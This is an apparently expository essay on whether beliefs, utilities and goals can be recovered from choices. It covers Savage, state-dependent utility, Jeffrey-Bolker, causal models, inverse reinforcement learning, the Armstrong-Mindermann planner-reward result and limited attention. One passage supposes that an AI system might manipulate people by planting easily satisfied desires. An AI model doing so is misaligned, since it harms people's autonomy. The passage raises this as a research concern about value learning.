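Since she prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam, *P* must be 1/2.
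2. *Measure utilities.* Set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, so that either gamble is worth 1/2. If she is indifferent between the gamble and a trip to Dublin, Dublin is worth 1/2. If she is also indifferent between Bangkok and a gamble on Cardiff or Dublin, Bangkok is worth 3/4. With enough destinations, we can go on halving the intervals.
3. *Measure other credences.* We now offer her Cardiff if a certain horse wins its race and Amsterdam if it loses. If she finds this exactly as good as Bangkok, her credence that the horse will win is 3/4.

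The coin can also separate the two versions of Franz, one whose desire for Starbucks coffee is twice as strong as his dislike of the walk and one whose desire is four times as strong as that dislike. If the coin decided whether he got coffee, the first would be indifferent about going, since 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the second would want to go.

### Savage's theorem

In 1954 Leonard Savage worked in the opposite order and started with credences. We ask the traveller whether she would rather get the trip to Cardiff if the horse wins or if the coin lands heads, with Amsterdam as the consolation prize. She presumably thinks the event she bets on is more likely. One of Savage's axioms requires her to bet on the same event whatever the better and worse prizes are.

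We can turn these comparisons into numbers by tossing the coin ten times. This gives 1,024 possible sequences of heads and tails, which we assume she thinks are equally likely. If she would rather bet on the horse than on any 307 of the sequences, but would rather bet on any 308 of them than on the horse, her credence that the horse will win is between 0.2998 and 0.3008. More tosses narrow the range. Once we know her credences, every act is a lottery with known chances, and we can measure her utilities by von Neumann and Morgenstern's method.

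Savage's other axioms include the *sure-thing principle*, which requires that when she chooses between two acts, she ignore any state in which they have the same outcome. Allais's gamblers violate it. If her preferences satisfy all the axioms, she ranks acts by expected utility, with a single set of credences and with utilities that are unique except for their zero and unit.

The theorem seems to answer the argument from belief, because a large enough set of choices can separate beliefs from wants even though no single choice can. But the set has to be very large. Savage's agent has preferences among all possible assignments of outcomes to states, including one that gives her a pleasant week of walking in Cardiff if Cardiff is under water.

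### A prize that is worth more in one state

The uniqueness result also has a gap. Suppose the worker has taken job *a*, and an observer wants to know how likely she thinks she is to still have it in a year. She is indifferent between winning £100 if she keeps the job and winning £100 if she loses it. By Savage's method, her credence in each is 0.5. But she would also be indifferent if she were 80 per cent sure of keeping the job and money were worth four times as much to her without it.

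To compare these interpretations, let the utility of a prize be its value in pounds. In the second interpretation, we multiply that utility by 0.625 if she keeps the job and by 2.5 if she loses it.

| Bet | Credences 0.5 and 0.5, money worth the same either way | Credences 0.8 and 0.2, utilities multiplied by 0.625 and 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| £100 if she keeps the job | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 0.8 × 62.5 = 50 |
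| £100 if she loses it | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 0.2 × 250 = 50 |
| £60 if she keeps it, £20 if she loses it | 30 + 10 = 40 | 0.8 × 37.5 + 0.2 × 50 = 40 |

Every other bet also has the same expected utility in both interpretations, so no choice between bets could tell them apart. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives the general construction. If *P* is one set of credences and *Q* is any other, and neither gives any state a credence of zero, then

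$$\sum_s P(s)\,u(A(s))=\sum_s Q(s)\left[\frac{P(s)}{Q(s)}\,u(A(s))\right].$$

The term in square brackets is a utility that depends on the state as well as the outcome. With such utilities, her choices are compatible with any credences, as long as none is zero.

Savage's axioms do rule out some ways in which utility could depend on the state. The worker would violate them if she preferred a briefcase to groceries when she kept her job, but groceries to a briefcase when she lost it. She would also violate them if losing her job quadrupled the value of money but left the value of chocolate unchanged, because she would bet on keeping the job when the prize was chocolate but be indifferent between betting on keeping it and on losing it when the prize was money. But she could still satisfy the axioms if losing her job multiplied the value of every prize by the same factor. As *A Theory of Bayesian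 Decision Making* explains, Savage's credences are unique only by a convention that a prize has the same utility in every state, and no choice could refute this convention.

It isn't always obvious how to apply the convention either. Baccelli adapts an example from Mark Schervish and colleagues in which a pound will be worth one dollar if the government wins an election and half a dollar if it loses. An agent is indifferent between winning £1 if the government wins and winning £1 if it loses. An observer who assumes that a pound has the same utility either way concludes that the agent's credence in a government win is 1/2. Another observer offers the agent bets in dollars. One dollar buys one pound if the government wins and two if it loses, so the agent values a dollar on a loss twice as much as a dollar on a win. If this observer assumes that a dollar has the same utility either way, he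 concludes that the agent's credence in a win is 1/3. The agent's choices satisfy Savage's axioms in both currencies.

Ramsey's method has the same problem. The worker doesn't mind which of two prizes she gets if she keeps her job and which she gets if she loses it, so keeping her job passes his test for an even chance. Ramsey would object that she cares about her job for its own sake, so keeping it isn't ethically neutral. Baccelli replies that requiring neutrality amounts to assuming that prizes have the same utility whether or not the event happens, which is the assumption in question.

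The assumption is reasonable for a coin toss, but much less so for unemployment, illness or death, which are among the events people most often insure against. An observer can ignore the problem when predicting which bets the worker will accept, but not when trying to find out whether she is worried about her job.

### Ways to recover the credences

If the worker came to believe she had an even chance of keeping her job, the two interpretations would predict different choices. Under the first, she would still be indifferent between the £100 bets. Under the second, the bet on losing her job would be worth 0.5 × 250 = 125 and the bet on keeping it only 31.25. But an observer who tells her the chance is even has to assume she believes it, and the observer was supposed to learn her beliefs from the bets.

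The economists Jacques Drèze and Edi Karni proposed using acts that change the probabilities of the states. Suppose the second interpretation is correct, and that taking every Friday off would raise the worker's credence that she will lose her job from 0.2 to 0.4. The observer offers her bets that come with Fridays off and bets that don't, and works out how much each pound is worth to her:

| | £1 if she keeps the job | £1 if she loses it |
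|---|---|---|
| Working Fridays | 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5 | 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 |
| Taking Fridays off | 0.6 × 0.625 = 0.375 | 0.4 × 2.5 = 1 |

The observer sees only the totals: 0.5, 0.5, 0.375 and 1. If money were worth the same to her in both states, the totals in each row would be her credences. But the second row adds up to 1.375, and credences must add up to 1. To correct them, the observer multiplies the first column by some number *r* and the second by some number *t*, so that both rows add up to 1:

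$$0.5r+0.5t=1,\qquad 0.375r+t=1.$$

The only solution is *r* = 1.6 and *t* = 0.4. This gives credences of 0.8 and 0.2 if she works on Fridays, and 0.6 and 0.4 if she doesn't.

The method works only for events the agent thinks she can influence, which excludes the weather. It also requires that the act doesn't change what money is worth to her, as it might if she spent more on her free days. Drèze concluded that we can precisely define an agent's probability for an event only if she chooses that probability. Baccelli disagrees, arguing that choices can sometimes identify beliefs without such influence if the agent follows certain alternatives to expected utility theory.

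Other theorists have changed the axioms or allowed more kinds of evidence, including what agents say. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* gives axioms under which credences are unique among the states in which the agent prefers some prizes to others. The restriction makes sense, because an agent's bets look the same whether she thinks a state is impossible or doesn't care which prize she gets in it. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) compares two earlier systems. Only one guarantees unique credences, because the other depends on an auxiliary probability that the theorist picks arbitrarily.

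### Jeffrey and Bolker

Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) avoids the assumption that a prize has the same value in every state. Its agent ranks propositions by how much she would welcome the news that they are true. "I win £100 and keep my job" and "I win £100 and lose my job" are different propositions, and each has its own desirability, *D*. If *A* and *B* can't both be true, the desirability of "*A* or *B*" is an average:

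$$D(A\text{ or }B)=\frac{P(A)\,D(A)+P(B)\,D(B)}{P(A)+P(B)}.$$

The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved that a ranking with suitable properties has a representation of this kind. The representation is less unique than Savage's. If we give a desirability of 0 to a proposition that is certain to be true, we can replace the credences and desirabilities by

$$P'(A)=P(A)\,[1+c\,D(A)],\qquad D'(A)=\frac{D(A)}{1+c\,D(A)},$$

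for any number *c* that keeps 1 + *cD*(*A*) positive for every proposition. The ranking doesn't change.

Suppose the worker has a credence of 0.5 that she will keep her job. Keeping it has a desirability of 1, losing it has a desirability of −1, and all her desirabilities lie between −2 and 2. With *c* = 0.2, her credences become 0.6 and 0.4, and the desirabilities become about 0.83 and −1.25. With *c* = −0.2, the credences become 0.4 and 0.6. Her ranking therefore doesn't show whether she thinks she is more likely to keep her job or lose it.

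It does show more than her bets alone did. If her desirabilities come as close as we like to both −2 and 2, *c* must be between −0.5 and 0.5, so her credence in keeping her job must be between 0.25 and 0.75. If two propositions are equally desirable, the ratio of her credences in them is the same in every representation. If her desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, *c* must be 0 and all her credences are unique. James Joyce later restored uniqueness another way, by starting with two rankings of propositions, one by desirability and one by likelihood.

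Choices alone don't provide this extra information, because much of a Jeffrey ranking concerns things that aren't up to the agent. The worker can welcome the news that she will keep her job, but she usually can't choose to make it true. Adam's preference between both playing Dove and both playing Hawk is another example.

### Causal beliefs

Franz walks to Starbucks because of what he thinks the walk will cause. Two theorems show how to infer such beliefs, represented as causal models, from an agent's preferences about interventions.

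In *Causality*, Schenone (2017) imagines an econometrician, Alex, who studies how Mr Kane's ability and education affect his lifetime earnings. Alex first chooses an intervention that sets some of these variables, then bets money on the others. She treats education as a cause of earnings if changing his education, with his ability held fixed, would change how she bets on his earnings. For example, she might bet that he will earn over $100,000 a year if someone gives him a doctorate, and bet against it if someone stops his education after college. The bets must follow an intervention because, if Alex merely observed that he had a doctorate, she might take it as a sign of ability and expect high earnings for that reason.

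Schenone assumes that Alex maximises expected utility after every intervention, gives some credence to every state, and has left out no variable that could confuse cause with correlation. Three axioms then connect her causal judgements with her credences:

1. In any group of variables, at least one has no cause within the group, so causes never run in a circle.
2. If Alex is betting on a variable and knows or has set only some of its causes, she would pay something to learn the others.
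3. If neither of two variables causes the other, and Alex knows the causes of both, she would pay nothing to learn one before betting on the other.

Alex satisfies these axioms if and only if exactly one diagram of arrows represents both her causal judgements and the patterns of dependence in her credences. A fourth axiom requires her to bet on a variable the same way whether she observes the values of all its causes or sets some of them herself. An observer can then calculate her credences about interventions from her ordinary conditional credences. Schenone offers the axioms as standards for statistical models and doesn't claim that people satisfy them.

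Schenone also assumes that money is worth the same to Alex in every state. Suppose Kane is her brother, and money is worth four times as much to her if he earns little, because she would have to support him. Her credence that he will earn a lot is 0.8 if he has a doctorate and 0.5 if he stops after college. An observer who assumes that money is worth the same to her either way will infer credences of 0.5 and 0.2 from her bets. These credences are wrong, but they still differ, so the observer correctly infers that she thinks education affects earnings. But if his education also changed how much money was worth to her at each level of his earnings, the observer could infer a causal effect that she doesn't believe in.

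In *Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024), the agent ranks interventions instead of making side bets. The interventions can be conditional, such as "if unemployment is low, raise the interest rate", and the agent cares directly about their results. If a Federal Reserve official is indifferent between raising the rate to 5 per cent and raising it to 5 per cent while also fixing unemployment at 6 per cent, she presumably thinks unemployment would be 6 per cent anyway, so fixing it there would add nothing.

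Their main axioms apply this test to every variable. The agent must believe that each intervention leads to a definite value for each of the other variables. Setting a variable to the value it already has must change nothing, and effects must not run in a circle. She must also be certain how the variables depend on one another, and uncertain only about background conditions. If she is unsure which of two economic theories is true, an observer can treat that as a background condition. A further axiom, *cancellation*, applies to two paired lists of actions that, in every situation, contain the same interventions the same number of times. If she likes each action on the first list at least as much as its partner on the second, she must like the two actions in every pair equally.

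An agent satisfies the axioms if and only if she maximises expected utility according to some causal model. For the background conditions she doesn't rule out, the model is unique if and only if exactly one value passes the indifference test each time. If the official doesn't care whether unemployment is 6 or 7 per cent, both values can pass, and the observer can't tell which she expects. The test also requires her to compare interventions that she can't carry out, since no central bank can simply set unemployment at 6 per cent.

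Halpern and Piermont prove that the causal model is unique, but not that the credences are. In their theory, utilities can depend on background conditions that no intervention can change. An observer can therefore double the credence they attribute to the official in one condition relative to another, halve the relative utility of everything that happens in it, and predict the same choices. From her preferences, the observer may learn exactly what she thinks a higher interest rate would do in a boom and in a recession, but not which she thinks is coming.

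## Can goals be recovered from sequences of actions that may contain mistakes?

Ramsey's and Savage's agents always choose the act with the highest expected utility. People often don't, and most of their choices come in sequences, where one action changes what they can do next. To infer someone's goals, an observer has to tell whether an action that seems to achieve nothing is a step towards a later goal or a mistake.

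### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

The usual model of choice over time is a *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability *p*(*s*′|*s*, *a*) that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. A *reward function* gives the agent's reward *r*(*s*, *a*) for taking *a* in *s*. A *discount factor* β, between 0 and 1, says how much less a reward is worth for each step of delay. An agent that plans perfectly follows the policy with the highest expected value of

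$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\beta^t r(s_t,a_t).$$

*Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to work out an agent's reward function from its policy. The observer usually knows, or assumes, the transition probabilities and the discount factor. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) compare the method with one that economists developed separately for the same problem. In the largest application that they know of, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

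Consider a cat that is either in the garden or in the kitchen. Each minute it can stay where it is or go through the cat flap, which always works. The cat always goes into the kitchen and stays there. An obvious explanation is that it gets a reward of 1 for every minute in the kitchen. With a discount factor of 0.9, being in the kitchen is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and being in the garden is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the cat can be in the kitchen a minute later.

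But perhaps the cat gets 9 for going in, −9 for going out, and nothing for staying in either place. It still goes in at once, since waiting a minute would reduce the value of the 9 to 8.1. It then stays in, because going out and coming back would be worth −9 + 0.9 × 9 = −0.9.

The second reward function comes from the first by a general transformation, which Rawat and Rust describe. For any function *h* that assigns a number to each state, let

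$$r_h(s,a)=r(s,a)-h(s)+\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,h(s').$$

With *h* = 0 in the garden and *h* = 10 in the kitchen, this gives:

| State and action | *r* | 0.9 × *h*(next state) − *h*(current state) | *r*ₕ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden, stay | 0 | 0 − 0 | 0 |
| Garden, go in | 0 | 9 − 0 | 9 |
| Kitchen, stay | 1 | 9 − 10 | 0 |
| Kitchen, go out | 1 | 0 − 10 | −9 |

The transformation never changes the best policy. It adds an amount to the reward for reaching a state and, after discounting, subtracts the same amount at the next step. Over the agent's whole life, everything cancels except −*h* of the starting state, which the agent can't affect.

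The two cats behave differently if someone locks the flap. The first cat gains nothing by pushing it, so if pushing takes any effort, it gives up. The second cat gets 9 for every push and never stops. This assumes that the reward is for pushing. If the 9 were for arriving in the kitchen, the second cat would also gain nothing from pushing a locked flap, and the difference would disappear.

### Watching the agent in two environments

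An agent that always takes the best action reveals which action is best but not by how much. Its behaviour even fits a reward function that is the same everywhere, because every action is then equally good. For this reason, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study an agent that takes better actions more often but not always:

$$\pi(a|s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')/\lambda}}.$$

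Here π(*a*|*s*) is the probability of action *a* in state *s*, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the reward for *a* plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. A larger λ makes the choices more random. In this model, the agent likes variety in its actions for its own sake. Economists get the same formula by assuming instead that the agent always does what is best at that moment, but that an observer can see only some of its reasons.

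If λ is 1, each of the two cats goes in from the garden 71 per cent of the time and, once in the kitchen, stays there 71 per cent of the time. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward functions that produce a given policy in a single environment are exactly those of the form

$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a|s)+v(s)-\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,v(s'),$$

where *v* can be any function of the state. The observer is therefore short of one number for each state. The cat has four unknown rewards, and its behaviour supplies only two frequencies, one for the garden and one for the kitchen. If we set *v* to 0, the cat's reward in the garden is −0.34 for going in and −1.24 for staying. This reward function was made by copying out the cat's policy, much like the trivial utility function that fits any behaviour.

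Locking the flap supplies the missing information. The cat's actions no longer affect where it will be, so how often it pushes shows what pushing is worth in itself. The first cat pushes half the time and the second 99.99 per cent of the time. The observer can then return to the working flap. The logarithm of the odds of going in is 0.9, and it has two parts:

$$0.9=\underbrace{r(\text{go in})-r(\text{stay})}_{\text{reward now}}+0.9\times\underbrace{[V(\text{kitchen})-V(\text{garden})]}_{\text{difference in future value}}.$$

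For the first cat, the reward now is 0, so the kitchen must be worth 1 more than the garden. For the second cat, the reward now is 9, so the kitchen must be worth 9 less.

Cao and colleagues prove that an agent's behavior in two sufficiently different environments determines its reward function up to a constant, which doesn't affect what the agent does. The environments can differ in their transition probabilities or in the agent's discount factor. The environments are too similar if a non-constant *h* in one and a non-constant *h*′ in the other would change the reward function in the same way. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also derives this condition. For example, watching the cat become more patient while the flap stays locked would not help, because its actions never affect where it will be, so we can't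 infer from them which place it likes. With a working flap, a change in patience would be enough.

The theorem requires the observer to know λ, since doubling both λ and every reward leaves behaviour unchanged. Cao and colleagues cite a weaker result for agents that always choose an optimal action. If the reward depends only on the state, observing such an agent in several well-chosen environments determines the reward up to an additive constant and a change of scale.

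An observer who can't change the environment can assume more about the reward, such as that it depends only on where the cat is. This rules out the second cat's liking for going in, and by a condition in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), the cat's behaviour with the working flap then fixes the reward up to a constant. Economists often assume instead that they know the reward for one action in each state, a kind of assumption that Rawat and Rust call "far from innocuous". If they assumed that staying put is worth 0 in both places, they would infer 9 for going in and −9 for going out. These values would be wrong for a cat that just likes the kitchen, even though the model would fit its behaviour perfectly.

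### When the planning may be at fault

Cao and colleagues' agent makes random errors, but many human errors are systematic. For example, if someone has tried to quit smoking twenty times and still smokes every day, an observer who allowed only for random errors would conclude that this person wants to keep smoking.

To allow for any kind of error, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function and a *planner*. A planner *F* is a function that takes any reward function and returns a policy, so it includes all of the agent's skill and all of its biases. A pair (*F*, *r*) fits the agent if *F*(*r*) is the agent's policy. At least five pairs fit the cat that always goes into the kitchen and stays there:

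| How the cat plans | What it gets rewards for |
|---|---|
| Gets as much reward as possible in the long run | 1 for each minute in the kitchen |
| Gets as little reward as possible in the long run | −1 for each minute in the kitchen |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what its policy prescribes, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what its policy prescribes, 0 for anything else |
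| Follows its policy whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything |

The second cat in the table hates the kitchen and always does what is worst for itself, like the man who picks whatever will make him least happy. Any agent has a counterpart of this kind. If −*F* is the planner that does with *r* what *F* would do with −*r*, then

$$(-F)(-r)=F(r).$$

The last row proves something stronger. A planner that ignores rewards fits the cat's behaviour with any reward function at all.

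Observing the agent in more environments doesn't solve this problem. Locking the flap distinguished a cat that likes the kitchen from one that likes going in, but −*F* with −*r* produces the same actions as *F* with *r* in every environment.

The difference matters to anyone who wants to help, because carrying the cat into the kitchen is kind if the first row is right and the worst thing to do if the second is. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to a helper who can't rule out any reward function. Whatever the helper does, there is a reward function for which the resulting loss is at least half the largest loss possible.

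### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

Scientists also have many hypotheses that fit their data, and they usually prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether preferring simple pairs would pick out the intended pair, the one that matches our judgements about what the agent wants and where it goes wrong. They measure a pair's complexity *K* by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Their argument has three steps.

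1. *Every pair that fits contains the policy.* If we have a program for (*F*, *r*), we need only add an instruction to apply *F* to *r*.
2. *The policy is nearly enough to produce the last three rows of the table.* "Give 1 if the action is the one the policy prescribes" is a short instruction, and so is "take the action with the highest reward".
3. *Reversing a pair takes two minus signs.* A program for (*F*, *r*) therefore needs only a small addition to become a program for (−*F*, −*r*).

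Let *c* be the length of the longest addition. From the first two steps, if *D* is any of the last three rows and (*F*, *r*) is any pair that fits, then

$$K(D)\le K(F,r)+c.$$

These rows are therefore within *c* of the simplest pair, whichever pair that is. The intended pair and its reverse are within *c* of each other because of the third step.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the intended pair is much more complex than the simplest one. A full description of a human planner would have to cover every bias in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The description would have to include the size of that effect for each good and each person. It would also have to define what counts as an error, which people disagree about. Paul Slovic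 and Amos Tversky asked people about Allais's gambles and found that they disagreed about which choices were rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

This last part of the case seems the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that it is a conjecture. The intended pair contains information that the policy lacks, but it may not need a longer program. For example, the shortest program for the first million digits of π probably computes π, and so also determines the later digits. Similarly, if people's behaviour comes from goals and a set of biases, the shortest program for the behaviour may work by computing those goals and biases. The intended pair would then be about as simple as any other, and possibly slightly simpler than those in the last three rows, which need a few extra instructions.

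The proved results depend on the programming language. There are languages in which the program for the intended pair is a single character and the program for every other pair is extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring *c* to be small, but they note that nobody has a general account of which languages are reasonable.

The reversed pair is harder to dismiss, because which pair needs the extra minus signs depends on the programming language. Engineers often write programs that minimise a quantity, and in a language built for that purpose, the planner that gets as little as possible is built in. Even a few extra symbols can matter if we strongly favour short programs, but the choice of language is no evidence about whether a cat likes kitchens.

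Other measures of simplicity don't help much. Counting a program's running time as well as its length would penalise the third row, because the planner has to work out the policy again for each action it considers, but the last row runs as fast as the policy itself. Limiting only the reward function's complexity doesn't rule out the last row, and limiting only the planner's doesn't rule out the third. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would rule out all three of these rows. But we could still meet that requirement with a mixed pair that ignores rewards in some states and copies the policy into the reward function in others.

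Simplicity may still be a good guide to what the agent will do next. All the pairs in the table give the same prediction, so an observer who only wants to predict the cat's behavior doesn't need to choose between them.

### Deciding what counts as a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about what agents are likely to want or what counts as a fairly rational way of pursuing it. The observer can't get these from behaviour alone. People constantly judge one another's goals and mistakes, and often agree, so they must already share some assumptions of this kind.

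Even a weak assumption can rule out a lot. If the cat usually eats the food it likes better when two dishes are in front of it, it isn't perverse about food, and it would be odd if it were perverse only about kitchens. Dziewulski (2021), in *A comprehensive revealed preference approach to approximate utility maximisation*, assumes that people may choose a worse option, but only if it isn't much worse. If someone chooses *x* from a menu that contains *y*, then

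$$u(x)+\delta(y)\ge u(y),$$

where δ(*y*) is the largest loss of utility they might accept by passing over *y*. The observer also names some pairs in which one option is so clearly better that nobody would take the other when both are available.

Suppose a shopper may mistakenly pick any option that is at most δ worse than the best one available. If she takes five pears when she could have had six apples, we can't infer that she prefers the pears, only that they are at most δ worse than the apples. But if she would never take four apples when six were available, four apples must be more than δ worse than six. She must therefore prefer five pears to four apples. Dziewulski shows how to recover preferences in this way from choices that no exact maximiser would make.

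Some inconsistencies need a more direct judgement. Suppose a friend chooses *x* from {*x*, *y*} and *y* from {*x*, *y*, *z*}, and you want to give them one of the three as a present. Chambers and Hayashi (2008), in *Choice and individual welfare*, point out that you might favour *x*, because your friend chose it in a direct comparison with *y*, or *y*, because your friend chose it over more alternatives. They study rules for turning inconsistent choices into a ranking. Any rule that satisfies their axioms gives each choice from each menu a weight, then scores an option by adding up the weights of the choices in which your friend picked it. If the choice from the pair has weight 2 and the choice from the larger menu has weight 1, you should give *x*, and if the weights are swapped, you should give *y*. You have to supply the weights yourself, and Chambers and Hayashi don't claim that the resulting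 ranking is what your friend really prefers.

Armstrong and Mindermann also apply their pairs to manipulation. Someone sees a manipulative advertisement and buys the product. On one interpretation, they are rational and want the product whenever they have seen such an advertisement. On another, their desires are unchanged, and the advertisement made them act against those desires. Both interpretations fit everything the person would do with or without the advertisement. An AI system that gave even a small probability to the first interpretation might have a reason to manipulate people, because it could give them desires that were very easy to satisfy.

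### Learning how an agent goes wrong

An observer can try to learn an agent's mistakes from data instead of listing them in advance. One approach is to watch people in tasks where their goal is already known, such as a game they are trying to win, and assume that they plan the same way elsewhere. Armstrong and Mindermann describe early work that combined this idea with a second one, which was to start with a flexible model of a nearly rational planner and adjust it to fit an agent with systematic errors. Starting with a nearly rational planner is itself a normative assumption, since a perverse planner is far from that starting point.

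*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) treats some errors as failures of attention. A driver who passes too close to a cyclist may not care about cyclists or may not have noticed this one. In the paper's model, the agent forms a simplified picture of the situation, called a *construal*, and plans well within it. The agent's biases affect which construal it forms. The observer estimates these biases by finding the setting that makes the observed actions most likely, averaging over the possible construals. The paper notes that this can work in principle, given enough data and an accurate model of how the behaviour arises. But an observer whose model assumes that drivers care about cyclists will always attribute close passes to inattention.

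Sometimes even unlimited data can't reveal a bias. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves this for users who learn by trial and error but see the results in a distorted way. Suppose a slot machine pays out half the time, and a player remembers every win but only half of her losses. After 120 plays she remembers 60 wins and 30 losses, so she thinks it pays two times in three, and she may go on choosing it over a better machine forever. An unbiased player at a machine that really pays two times in three will reach the same belief. An observer who sees only which machines they play can't tell the two players apart.

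An intervention can separate them, and the paper proves that a series of trials with no reward is enough for a bias of this kind. In the example, the experimenter could make both machines pay nothing for the next 120 plays. The biased player would remember 60 wins and 90 losses, and think her machine pays 40 per cent of the time. The unbiased player would remember 80 wins and 160 losses, and put the figure at 33 per cent. If both know of another machine that pays 36 per cent of the time, only the unbiased player will switch to it. This experiment still assumes that both players want to win. If the first player wanted to lose and was bad at it, her choices could look the same.

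An observer might also look at how the agent reaches its decisions. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice plays poker against Bob. She holds two kings, and the cards on the table include a third king and two tens, so Bob can beat her only if he has the other two tens. She calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out that he is unlikely to have those cards. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he does have them. Calling is a sensible way to pursue either goal, even though the two goals are opposites here.

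If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is high, or estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is low. But we would have to know that the number we were looking at represented her chance of winning, which would be much harder to establish in a human brain.

### Options the agent never noticed

People often choose without looking at every option, an error economists have studied in particular detail. Someone who takes *y* when *x* is available may just have overlooked *x*. If we put no limit on what she might overlook, we can't infer anything about her preferences from her choices, because she may have noticed only the option she took.

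Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, add one restriction. Let Γ(*S*) be the set of options that she notices on menu *S*. She always picks the option she likes best in Γ(*S*), and Γ is an *attention filter*, which means that

$$\text{if } x\notin\Gamma(S),\text{ then }\Gamma(S\setminus\{x\})=\Gamma(S).$$

In other words, removing an option she hadn't noticed doesn't change what she notices. This seems reasonable for someone who looks only at the first page of search results, or only at the cheapest car, the safest car and the one that uses the least fuel. It can fail if someone learns something from the menu itself, as the woman did when her host offered her cocaine.

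A traveller chooses hotel *a* from {*a*, *b*, *c*} but hotel *c* from {*a*, *c*}. Removing *b* changes her choice, even though she hadn't chosen it. If she hadn't noticed *b* on the longer list, removing it wouldn't have changed which hotels she noticed, and she would have chosen *a* again. So she noticed *b*, and since she chose *a*, she prefers *a* to *b*.

Her choices don't show whether she prefers *a* or *c*. Perhaps she looks only at the hotel with the best reviews, which is *a*, and the cheapest one. On the longer list the cheapest is *b*, so she never sees *c*. When *b* is gone, *c* is the cheapest, so she sees it and likes it better than *a*. Alternatively, she may prefer *a* but have overlooked it on the shorter list.

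An observer can infer more if they know that she first rules out any hotel that another beats on both stars and price, then picks the one she ranks highest among the rest. She must have ruled out *c* from the longer list because *b* beats it on both, so she ranks *c* first, *a* second and *b* third.

Masatlioglu and colleagues' theory is also testable. Suppose the traveller chooses *b* from {*a*, *b*, *d*} but *d* from {*b*, *d*}. By the same reasoning, she prefers *b* to *a*. This contradicts the earlier result, so no single ranking and attention filter can explain all four choices.

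Limited attention can also overturn conclusions that seem to need no theory of how people choose. Bernheim and Rangel proposed that *x* is better for someone than *w* if they sometimes choose *x* when *w* is available and never choose *w* when *x* is. Suppose a shopper chooses phone *y* from {*w*, *x*, *y*, *z*}. She chooses *w* if *x* is removed, and *z* if both *x* and *y* are removed. The first change shows that she prefers *y* to *x*, and the second that she prefers *w* to *y*, so she must prefer *w* to *x*. But she may choose *x* from {*w*, *x*} and never choose *w* when *x* is available, because she never notices *w* when *x* is there. Bernheim and Rangel's rule then ranks *x* above *w*, the reverse of her preference.

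Choices alone don't always determine which theory to use. Carpentiere and Petralia (2025) show in *Limited attention and models of choice* that many other models of choice are special cases of limited attention, each with its own kind of attention filter. A shopper whose choices fit Masatlioglu and colleagues' theory may therefore have seen every phone and rejected some for reasons of her own. Their theory also has a reversed counterpart, in which she always picks the worst phone she notices and every preference they infer is backwards.

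## Can experiments show which systems are agents and what they pursue?

Economists who analyse choices and engineers who infer rewards from behaviour usually assume that the system they are watching is an agent. This is a safe assumption for shoppers and cats, but a stone also maximises some utility function, so finding a function that fits a system's behaviour doesn't show that the system pursues anything. Some researchers have looked for experiments that would show whether a system pursues something, and what it pursues, without having to guess the goal in advance.

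### The rock in the pipe

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) contrasts a firm that sets its price to maximise profit with a rock that rolls into a pipe and happens to be exactly the right size to block it. The rock stops the water about as well as an agent that wanted to stop it could have. But if the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same size and water would flow past it, whereas the firm would charge a different price if customers became more sensitive to price and it found out.

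Under one definition, an agent is a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions had different effects. An observer can test for this by changing those effects and seeing whether the system's policy changes.

### A mouse on ice

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy. It reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides to the opposite one. There is cheese in the right-hand square with probability 0.9, and in the left-hand square if not. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

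$$0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.7.$$

If it goes left, its chance is 0.3. A mouse that wants cheese and knows the odds therefore goes right. But so would a mouse that likes the right-hand square, or one that always turns right out of habit. To separate them, an observer can change the ice and the cheese, giving the mouse time to learn the new odds:

| Chance of reaching the chosen square | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Wants cheese | Likes the right-hand square | Turns right by habit |
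|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | Right | Right | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | Left | Right | Right |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | Left | Left | Right |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | Right | Left | Right |

In the last row, the mouse that wants cheese goes right because it will probably slide left, where the cheese probably is.

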